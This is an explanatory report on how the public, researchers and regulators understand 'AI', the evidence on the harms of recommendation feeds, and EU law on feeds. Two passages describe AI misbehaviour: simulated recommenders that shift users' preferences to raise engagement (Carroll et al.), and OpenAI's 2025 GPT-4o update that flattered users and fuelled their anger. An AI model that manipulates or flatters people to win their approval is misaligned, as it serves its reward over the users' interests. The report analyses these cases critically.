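A survey by Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling and research organisation, comes closest to directly measuring what people take "AI" to mean. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults for "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". People answered in their own words, and Pew sorted the answers into categories. The question comes before any mention of ChatGPT in Pew's published list, so the survey probably didn't prompt people to name it.

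Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that chatbots were the most common answer, given by 29% of respondents, including people who named a brand. Another 6% named generative AI or language models, bringing the total to 35%. If the 7% who mentioned images and videos meant generated ones, the total for generative AI is 42%. Another 8% mentioned robots and science fiction, 3% search engines, and 2% social media. A further 16% gave answers that fit none of Pew's categories, and 8% gave no answer.

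Chatbots are therefore by far the most common association, though not for a majority of people. The question also doesn't measure what else people count as AI. Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still count TikTok's feed as AI, just as someone who thinks of a robin when asked to name a bird still counts penguins as birds.

People used to associate AI more strongly with robots. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) cites a British survey in which 155 of the 622 people who described AI equated it with robots. In August 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans to pick their first association from a list of ten. Robotic automation led with 20%, ahead of text-generation tools with 13% and customer support chatbots with 10%. People aged 45 and over were most likely to choose robotics, while younger adults were more likely to choose text generation.

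Picking from a list is different from answering freely, so the surveys don't necessarily show that chatbots overtook robots between 2023 and 2026. When YouGov let people use their own words, chatbots were already among the most common answers, along with robots and virtual assistants.

### Recognising AI in everyday products

People recognise more kinds of AI when someone describes the product to them. For *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, Pew Research Center gave 11,004 US adults a six-question test in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Each question had four possible answers, one of which used AI, and a "not sure" option. In one question, the right answer was a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep, and the wrong answers were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter.

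| Use of AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that recognise faces | 62% |
| Music playlist recommendations | 57% |
| Spam filters | 51% |

Two of the six are recommender systems, and people identified the shopping recommender about as often as they identified chatbots. Only 30% got all six right. Among adults under 30, 65% identified the music recommendations, compared with 39% of those aged 65 and over.

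Multiple-choice questions overstate how many people recognize AI, because some people guess correctly. If everyone who didn't know the answer about product recommendations had guessed at random among the four options, only 52% would have had to know it for 64% to answer correctly (52% plus a quarter of the remaining 48%). People could also rule out a thermometer without having much idea of what AI is.

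A second YouGov poll, from August 2023, asked another 1,000 Americans whether each of ten technologies was an example of AI. For a chatbot that answers customers' questions, 76% said yes. For a fitness tracker, described in almost the same words as in Pew's test, only 46% did. Trackers had been 3 points ahead of chatbots in Pew's test and were now 30 points behind. This suggests that either eight months of ChatGPT had led people to associate the word more with chatbots, or the yes-or-no format revealed a difference that multiple choice had hidden. YouGov drew its sample from an opt-in panel, and the margin of error of about 4 points is too small to account for the gap.

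A survey by the polling company Gallup and Telescope, a nonprofit foundation, produced a more striking figure. Gallup (2025) questioned 3,975 US adults in late November and early December 2024. Only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, yet 99% had used at least one of six products that Gallup counts as AI-enabled. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists them as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media platforms. At least 63% of adults must therefore have used one of the six without reporting any use of AI. (Tech Brew got this the wrong way round and wrote that 64% had reported using such products.)

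Gallup measured the two percentages, but its conclusion that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without being aware of it is an interpretation. People may know that a learned model picks their videos and still not think of watching them as using an AI product. Similarly, a bus passenger who knows that the bus has a diesel engine might say no if asked whether they had used a diesel engine this week.

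The 99% also depends on what Gallup counts as AI. Tech Brew gives the survey's definition as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", and people can reasonably disagree about whether a weather app does that. Gallup's release has no separate figure for social media, so we can't tell how many TikTok users overlooked the feed. Ellyn Maese, a research consultant at Gallup, told Axios that the gap reflects confusion between "just a computer program" and true AI. Her explanation is plausible, but the published results don't test it.

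Pew's 2026 figures show that many people don't use "AI" to mean only chatbots. In the survey, 36% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 16% used a chatbot that often, so at least 20% must have been counting something else as well. They may have been counting feeds, or the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 60% said they read and which language models also write. Only 22% reported such frequent contact in February 2024, when feeds were already part of daily life, so most of the growth since then probably comes from chatbots and other generative tools.

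None of these results shows whether people think TikTok's feed is AI. Pew's 2022 test had no item on social media, and Gallup reported on use. The surveys are good evidence that people mostly associate "AI" with chatbots, but much weaker evidence that they wouldn't call a feed AI.

### Researchers, officials and journalists

Professionals don't all use the word the same way either. In 2019, Krafft and colleagues asked 98 AI researchers whether six technologies were based on AI, without defining the term. 93% agreed at least somewhat for Apple's voice assistant Siri, 80% for automatic number-plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photos, and 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. Only 11% agreed for infrared cameras, and nobody did for binoculars. The list had no recommender system, but most of the researchers evidently didn't think AI has to hold a conversation.

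In an earlier study by three of the same researchers, government employees did not count number-plate readers or the photo software as AI. Such disagreements matter because officials who don't consider a plate reader to be AI may not apply a law about AI to it.

Krafft and colleagues also compared written definitions of AI, using Russell and Norvig's distinction between definitions based on likeness to humans and those based on an ideal of rationality. Eighteen researchers wrote their own definitions, and 72% of these were based on rationality. The sample is small, and the two people who classified the definitions initially agreed on only 56% of them. But in a second survey, of 86 researchers, 65% preferred an example definition based on rationality, so the result seems fairly solid.

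In policy documents, by contrast, most definitions emphasised comparison with human thought or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 documents published between 2017 and 2019 by governments, companies and other organisations, and put the share of such definitions at 57%. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

Krafft and colleagues infer from this that policy may concentrate on hypothetical humanlike machines and neglect systems already in use. They measured the difference in definitions but not its effect on policy. The documents they studied predate ChatGPT, so the gap they found is not between chatbots and feeds. It may still have made such a gap more likely, because a chatbot resembles a person much more than a feed does. As a remedy, they recommended the OECD's 2019 definition because it covers existing systems.

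Kaiser charted the terms used in US national media from November 2020 to November 2023 in *"AI" discourse as misinformation*, an essay for Nieman Lab, a site about journalism. Reporters typically wrote "AI" instead of specifying "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a hypothetical system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Kaiser argues that this misinforms readers because, after decades of films about AI, they may take a story about a chatbot to be about something like Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films.

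Kaiser's essay gives measured word counts but only argues that readers are harmed. It doesn't discuss recommenders, and a count of "AI" cannot show what the word referred to, since articles about TikTok's feed and about ChatGPT would both add to the total. The study of ChatGPT's effect on news coverage described earlier is better evidence of what readers were likely to associate with the term.

Experts sometimes use the broad and narrow senses of "AI" together. In *Is the TikTok threat really about AI?*, published in January 2025, Nover quoted Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins University's business school, as saying that TikTok "is AI, but not the kind that is fueling today's global AI race". Dai explained that the feed optimises engagement and influence, whereas ChatGPT creates things.

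The first part of this expert's assertion, that TikTok is AI, agrees with the definitions examined above. The second part is a judgement about which technologies matter in the rivalry between the United States and China, and is more open to dispute. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told Nover that the algorithm was more relevant to the AI race than the data TikTok collects. Lu thought this was why China had said that ByteDance could not sell the recommendation algorithm without government approval.

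Dai's comparison of the feed to reinforcement learning, the technique behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, is also loose because ByteDance's published rankers use supervised learning. Systems such as PLUM have since brought the two "kinds" closer together.

### Whether the name changes the judgement

If people judged the same software alike under any name, the choice between "AI" and "the algorithm" would matter less. The second experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which 622 people read about a worker named Chris, suggests that they don't. These were the average ratings when the system assessed Chris's phone calls with customers:

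| Name of the system | Fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 |

"Computer program" is about as ordinary a name as software can have, yet its ratings were much closer to those of "artificial intelligence" than to those of "algorithm". So the grand, slightly threatening sound of "artificial intelligence" doesn't seem to explain the difference. The word "algorithm" seems to have improved the ratings, perhaps by suggesting impartial calculation, though the experiment didn't test this.

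The system's task mattered more than its name. The participants, recruited online, only read a story and reported their opinions, so their ratings don't show whether a name changes what people do.

Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, did measure behaviour. In their first study, 115 people said whether they would prefer advice from a human or from a system under one of several names. One task was to predict stock prices and the other was to judge romantic attraction. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to a name and a task and measured how far they followed the advice. Researchers usually express this as a fraction. If you estimate a share price at $100, receive advice of $140 and settle on $110, you have moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, so its weight is 0.25.

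People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more, whether the task was objective or subjective. This supports Langer and colleagues' finding that people trust an "algorithm" more than some alternatives, and extends it to behavior. It is not a direct replication, because the main comparison was with "chatbot" instead of "artificial intelligence" and the tasks had nothing to do with employees.

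*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust a product more when it is described in human-like terms, such as software that "knows" or "decides" things. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, each with one human-like description and one plain one, and asked 954 people to choose between the two products in each pair. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description.

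Inie and colleagues varied the style of a whole description, not the name of the system, so their result doesn't contradict the other two. Their result also hides some differences between products. One of the eight pairs was made up of recommender systems. In the first of the two main studies, people asked which of that pair they would trust for their own use chose the one with the human-like description 185 times out of 323, or 57%. Chance would not easily produce that split, but one or two such results are less surprising among eight pairs.

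## Risks of recommendation feeds and the evidence for them

Whether a feed is called AI may affect how much people trust it, but it doesn't change what the feed does to them. Many of the harms that people attribute to feeds stem from the fact that a platform cannot record whether videos were worth someone's time. Its engineers instead train the ranker on things it can record, such as whether people finish, like or reply to a video, so engagement stands in for what users value.

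What people engage with often matches what they want to see, since they tend to finish videos they enjoy. But people also reply to posts that make them angry, and the record of a reply doesn't include the reason for it. Late at night, they watch things they wouldn't have chosen in advance.

In a simple model, ranking posts by engagement can leave viewers better or worse off than showing posts in random order, depending on how much annoyance harms them. Suppose that a post's engagement is *e* = *v* + *a*, where *v* is how much the viewer values the post and *a* is how much it annoys them, both measured relative to the average post. Suppose also that *v* and *a* are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Posts with *e* = 2 then have, on average, *v* = 1 and *a* = 1. If a unit of annoyance harms the viewer half as much as a unit of value benefits them, these posts leave them,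 on average, 0.5 better off than an average post would. If it harms them one and a half times as much, they are 0.5 worse off, and a feed in random order would be better for them. The engagement data are the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell from them which case it is in.

### What users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranker, and the researchers also obtained the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

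The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations (SD) more anger than the chronological ones, which on a bell curve would move a tweet from the middle to about the 68th percentile. They also expressed 0.24 SD more hostility towards the other political side, and readers felt 0.17 SD worse about that side afterwards.

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they preferred the ranked tweets by only 0.06 SD, and they liked the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD less than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so what people did differed from what they said they wanted, at least for politics.

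Ranking by what people say they want has the drawback that it can show them less from the other political side. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, then kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When tweets tied, ranking the less hostile ones higher, instead of ordering them at random, removed much of this hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

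The audit covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, but a later study of 715 X users had consistent results. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), researchers surveyed the users about 19 basic values and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI also says the feed moves further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at interpreting their behaviour, but a comparison of two feeds cannot establish this because it doesn't measure change over time.

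Engineers could let users influence how their feeds are ranked. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let people set a weight for each value, much as a platform sets a weight for each kind of engagement. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones.

### Feedback loops

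A ranker learns from reactions to videos that the feed selected, and this can preserve its mistakes. Suppose a viewer would finish 60% of chess videos but the ranker estimates 20%, while its estimate of 50% for cooking is correct. If the feed always plays the video with the highest estimate, the viewer gets only cooking. The platform collects no data on how the viewer reacts to chess, so the estimate stays wrong, and the viewer's history looks like that of someone devoted to cooking. Douyin adds randomness to its recommendations, which is one way to break this loop.

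Ranking can also create feedback loops by changing what people post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. Chronological feeds then contain more incivility too, so comparing them with ranked feeds, as in the Twitter comparison, can understate how much ranking has changed over the years.

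Users also adapt by following accounts that the ranker has shown them, and posts from those accounts later appear in their chronological feed. This loop is important for the experiments on political attitudes.

### Changing the user to suit the feed

The most worrying feedback loop would be one in which the feed changes the viewer's own tastes. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the AI textbook quoted earlier, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that systems built to maximise clicks over the long run will adapt to people and also "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable".

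An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a viewer finishes 60% of gardening videos and 40% of political ones. A ranker that looks only one video ahead always picks gardening, and the viewer finishes 60 out of 100 videos. But suppose that seeing 20 political videos would interest this viewer in politics enough to finish 80% of later ones. An all-politics feed of 100 videos would then get 20 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.8 = 72 finishes. Training that rewards total finishes would favour politics, even though the software has no concept of politics or persuasion.

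The danger therefore depends on how engineers train the system. Douyin's published rankers learn to predict immediate reactions, so their training does not favour sacrificing completed views now to get more later. Reinforcement learning, which Kuaishou uses for OneRec, can favour that trade-off. A company could also favour similar trade-offs by manually choosing the ranker that made people most active months later. ByteDance tracked RankMixer's effect on users' active days for eight months, but nothing suggests that the increase came from changing their tastes.

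Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, put the argument into mathematical form, with Russell as one of the co-authors. A list of numbers **u**<sub>t</sub> represents a user's preferences at time *t*, and another list **x** represents an item. As in matrix factorisation, the value of the item to the user is the dot product **u**<sub>t</sub> · **x**. The user sees a selection of items and picks one with a probability proportional to

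e^(β **u**<sub>t</sub> · **x**),

adjusted for how common the item is in the selection. With a large β, the user nearly always picks the best match. With a β near zero, the choice is close to random. The selection also influences the user's next preferences, **u**<sub>t+1</sub>.

If engagement is the only measure, a recommender that completely replaced somebody's preferences would score well as long as the person stayed engaged. Carroll and colleagues therefore also score each recommender's choices against the preferences the user had at the start, and separately against those the user would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommendations are a rough stand-in for how tastes change without a recommender.

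They tried this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting at around 130 degrees. The researchers made these users more predictable in certain other directions, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The "one-step" recommender in the table maximised immediate engagement, and the "long-run" ones maximised the total:

| Recommender | Engagement | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
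|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender pushed users' tastes towards a single point and got the most engagement, but its recommendations had about zero value when judged by the users' original tastes. The one-step recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly, so looking only one step ahead reduces the problem without removing it.

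Training on all three scores kept users much closer to their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but it was about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. ByteDance adopts new rankers for gains of around 1% in time spent, so a platform would be unlikely to accept that loss voluntarily.

All of this happened in simulation. The simulated users followed an economic model of how people choose their preferences, and the researchers picked a setup in which an incentive to manipulate would be visible. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

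Russell goes further in *Human Compatible* (2019), writing that algorithms already change people in this way and listing "the resurgence of fascism" among the consequences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum that quotes this passage, accepts the argument in principle but doubts that it describes current feeds. The writer argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, or small beside the gain from showing people what they already like. The writer also points out that introducing somebody to a new channel changes what they know about, which is different from changing what they want.

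The objection is a good one. The field experiments described below include a case in which a feed shifted people's opinions, but none in which a system did so because the new opinions made people easier to predict. Russell's argument identifies a real incentive in some kinds of training, but it doesn't explain any harm measured so far. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) extends the argument to any machine that serves people's preferences, which might gradually change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, as propaganda does.

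### A chatbot that flattered its users

Language models can go wrong in a similar way when developers train them on users' reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

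Part of the cause was reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI combines several reward signals to rate the model's answers. The relative weights of the signals affect the result, much as the weights in a feed's scoring formula do. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

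The effect of training on ratings is hard to isolate in this episode because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI gave only an "early assessment" of what each change had contributed.

In OpenAI's A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April, began restoring the previous version the next day, and later said the release had been the wrong decision. If a measure is a poor stand-in for what users value, an A/B test that relies on the same measure is unlikely to reveal the problem.

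A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, closer to a stated preference than watch time is, yet training on it still helped make GPT‑4o sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But if the model can influence how satisfied people say they are, training it for long-term satisfaction introduces the incentive that Carroll and colleagues studied.

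### The 2020 election experiments

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, together ran the largest experiments on feed ranking on the two platforms around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the ordinary ranked feed.

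Iyer (2023) summarises the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the two platforms, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation, knowledge of the election or political participation. In another experiment, they cut the content people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

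There are several possible reasons. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, suggested in CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that a few months may be too short, that the platforms had already existed for many years, or that people have other sources of information. The people with chronological feeds also saw posts from friends whose own feeds were still ranked. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

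Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) reported in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the group with the ordinary feed did not have Facebook's usual ranking. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. In separate data from Meta, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election.

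This weakens the finding that Facebook's ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources, but may not overturn it. The original study found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed. Even if the emergency changes had caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less, because 0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues say less about attitudes, but they note that some of the other results might not recur with Facebook's usual ranking.

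### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a better explanation for the missing effects on attitudes, which is that switching a ranked feed off may not undo the effects of first switching it on. X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could test both changes without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, about a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand.

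The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed on the feed they already had:

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
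| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

The accounts that people follow help to explain the asymmetry. X's ranked feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one, while conservative posts made up 17.1% and 14.6% respectively. People who switched the ranking on started following more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feed if they had later switched the ranking off. An experiment that only switches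 ranking off, as the one on Facebook did, would miss this effect.

The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences but could not rule out others, such as a stronger wish for control. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The results come from X in 2023, under an owner with strong political views, and provide little evidence about TikTok.

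### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one kind of content instead of the whole ranking, and did find an effect on feelings about the other party (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*; later version in *Science*, 2025). In July and August 2024, 1,256 American X users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their For You feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. These made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

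After three days without any change, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts far down the feed for some people and adding extra ones for others. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer at the end (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

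These are small changes for one person. Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That makes them sound larger, but it is a fair comparison for a one-week change. The confidence intervals only just exclude zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100 respectively, but these differences did not appear in the final survey.

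The experiment shows that the position of hostile posts matters, but not how much hostility X's own ranking adds. Piccardi and colleagues think that engagement ranking probably amplifies such posts, because political posts attract more engagement than others. In their own data, however, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which weakens the inference. Moving the hostile posts caused no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, which is good news for platforms.

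### Test accounts on TikTok

Much of the evidence about TikTok comes from accounts that researchers or journalists set up and control. The Wall Street Journal created more than 100 automated accounts for a 2021 investigation. One of them lingered on videos about sadness, and within about 40 minutes such videos filled most of its feed. The account had not liked or searched for anything, so watch time was enough to change what TikTok recommended.

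For *Deadly by Design* (2022), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up eight new accounts with a stated age of 13. They paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. One account was shown a video about suicide within 2.6 minutes, and another was shown one about eating disorders within 8 minutes. For *Driven into Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International and its partners ran more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts that sought out mental health content were about mental health and potentially harmful. That was about ten times as many as were shown to accounts with no such interest.

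TikTok objected that the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test accounts did not behave like real people. The objection is partly fair, because few teenagers like every video on one sad subject and ignore the rest. The group also did not distinguish videos that encourage self-harm from videos about recovery. But artificial accounts are the right way to test how the feed responds to a given behaviour, as in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues described earlier, in which unwanted topics often returned. These audits are good evidence of what the feed can show a vulnerable user, but they don't measure how often it does so or how the videos affect the person watching.

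### Adolescents' mental health

That last question is the most disputed. Rates of depression and anxiety among American teenagers rose in the 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that the new technology was a major cause. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book for *Nature*, replied that the research doesn't support this, and that young people who already have problems may use social media more.

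Researchers also dispute the size of the statistical link. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge object that this figure mixes social media with television and other screens. They put the correlation for girls who use social media at 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain roughly 2% to 4% of the variation. Neither figure shows the direction of causation.

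American authorities have drawn different conclusions from much the same research. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. Later that year, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Both conclusions can be true, because failing to prove harm does not establish safety, and a population average could hide serious harm to a minority.

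Even if researchers established whether social media is harmful, that would not show whether ranking is responsible. Suppose a girl sleeps badly after an evening on TikTok. The ranker may have selected upsetting videos, but she might have found the same videos through a search. Autoplay may have kept her watching, and she might have slept just as badly after spending two hours on any other activity. The European Commission's case against TikTok covers features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as well as the recommender. Surveys that ask teenagers how many hours they spend on social media do not separate these influences.

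Experiments in which people leave a platform combine them too. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. The 2020 election project included a similar experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram.

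Gauthier and colleagues changed only the feed setting and found no significant effect on adults' wellbeing. Ranking may still matter, as well as time on the platform. They estimated that switching the ranking on lowered wellbeing by 0.03 SD, with enough uncertainty to allow for an effect as large as those of leaving Facebook or Instagram. The effects of ranking and time are also hard to separate, because ranking affects how long people stay. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds were chronological.

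None of these experiments changed only the ranking of teenagers' feeds. TikTok users in the European Union can turn off personalised recommendations while keeping the rest of the app, so researchers could run such a study there without the company's cooperation, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X.

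## European law: the same feed under two statutes

TikTok's European users can turn off personalised recommendations because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online platforms. The AI Act, passed in 2024, has no such rule, although TikTok's feed meets its definition of an AI system. Most of the legal duties covering feeds in Europe come from the DSA and apply whether or not the feed is AI.

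### What the AI Act requires of a feed

The AI Act imposes no requirements on most AI systems. According to paragraph 63 of the European Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI, the exceptions are systems covered by the bans in Article 5, the rules for high-risk systems in Article 6, or the transparency rules in Article 50. A separate chapter of the Act regulates general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

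Article 50 mainly concerns chatbots and generated content. Providers must tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, sound and video. Swiping through TikTok is arguably a direct interaction with its ranking system, but even then the company would only have to notify users.

The bans in Article 5 are stricter and have applied since 2 February 2025. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour if its system has that effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide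 turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a feed keeps a viewer awake until three in the morning, night after night. A regulator might be able to show that the viewer would otherwise have gone to bed and that the lost sleep did significant harm. It would be harder to show that the feed used a banned technique, because choosing videos that someone is likely to finish is not deceptive in itself. The word "purposefully" also fits badly with a ranker that learned its behaviour from data without anyone planning the result, as the simulated recommenders of Carroll and colleagues did.

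Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it applies more easily to teenagers' feeds. In separate guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission describes a game that analyses individual children's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A feed that held a 13-year-old's attention in a similar way might break the same rule. But the regulator would have to prove that significant harm was at least reasonably likely, and researchers disagree about how much feeds harm adolescents.

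### The high-risk listing that Parliament wanted

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers of systems for these uses must manage risks, check their training data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, and entertainment is not on the list.

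The high-risk list in Annex III includes AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed shifted some political opinions, but that effect doesn't prove that X intended the feed to influence voting. Annex III also covers AI that places targeted job advertisements. A model that selects who sees a job ad can therefore be high-risk while the model that selects the videos around it is not, even if engineers built both the same way.

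The European Parliament adopted its position on the draft Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It proposed expanding the list in Annex III to include AI systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend content posted by users. "Very large" is a DSA category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Parliament justified the addition by these platforms' influence on online safety, public opinion and elections.

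Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on the Act in December 2023, in a text that left these recommenders off the list. Recital 118 suggests that this was because the DSA's risk-management rules already cover AI systems that form part of a very large platform. Under the recital, the platform is therefore presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

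If the listing had survived, the definition of AI would have mattered far more to platforms. A platform that ranked posts by a handwritten formula would not have been subject to the high-risk rules, and one that used logistic regression could have argued that it was also exempt, citing the Commission's disputed exclusions. The others would have had to document and assess their rankers before putting them into service.

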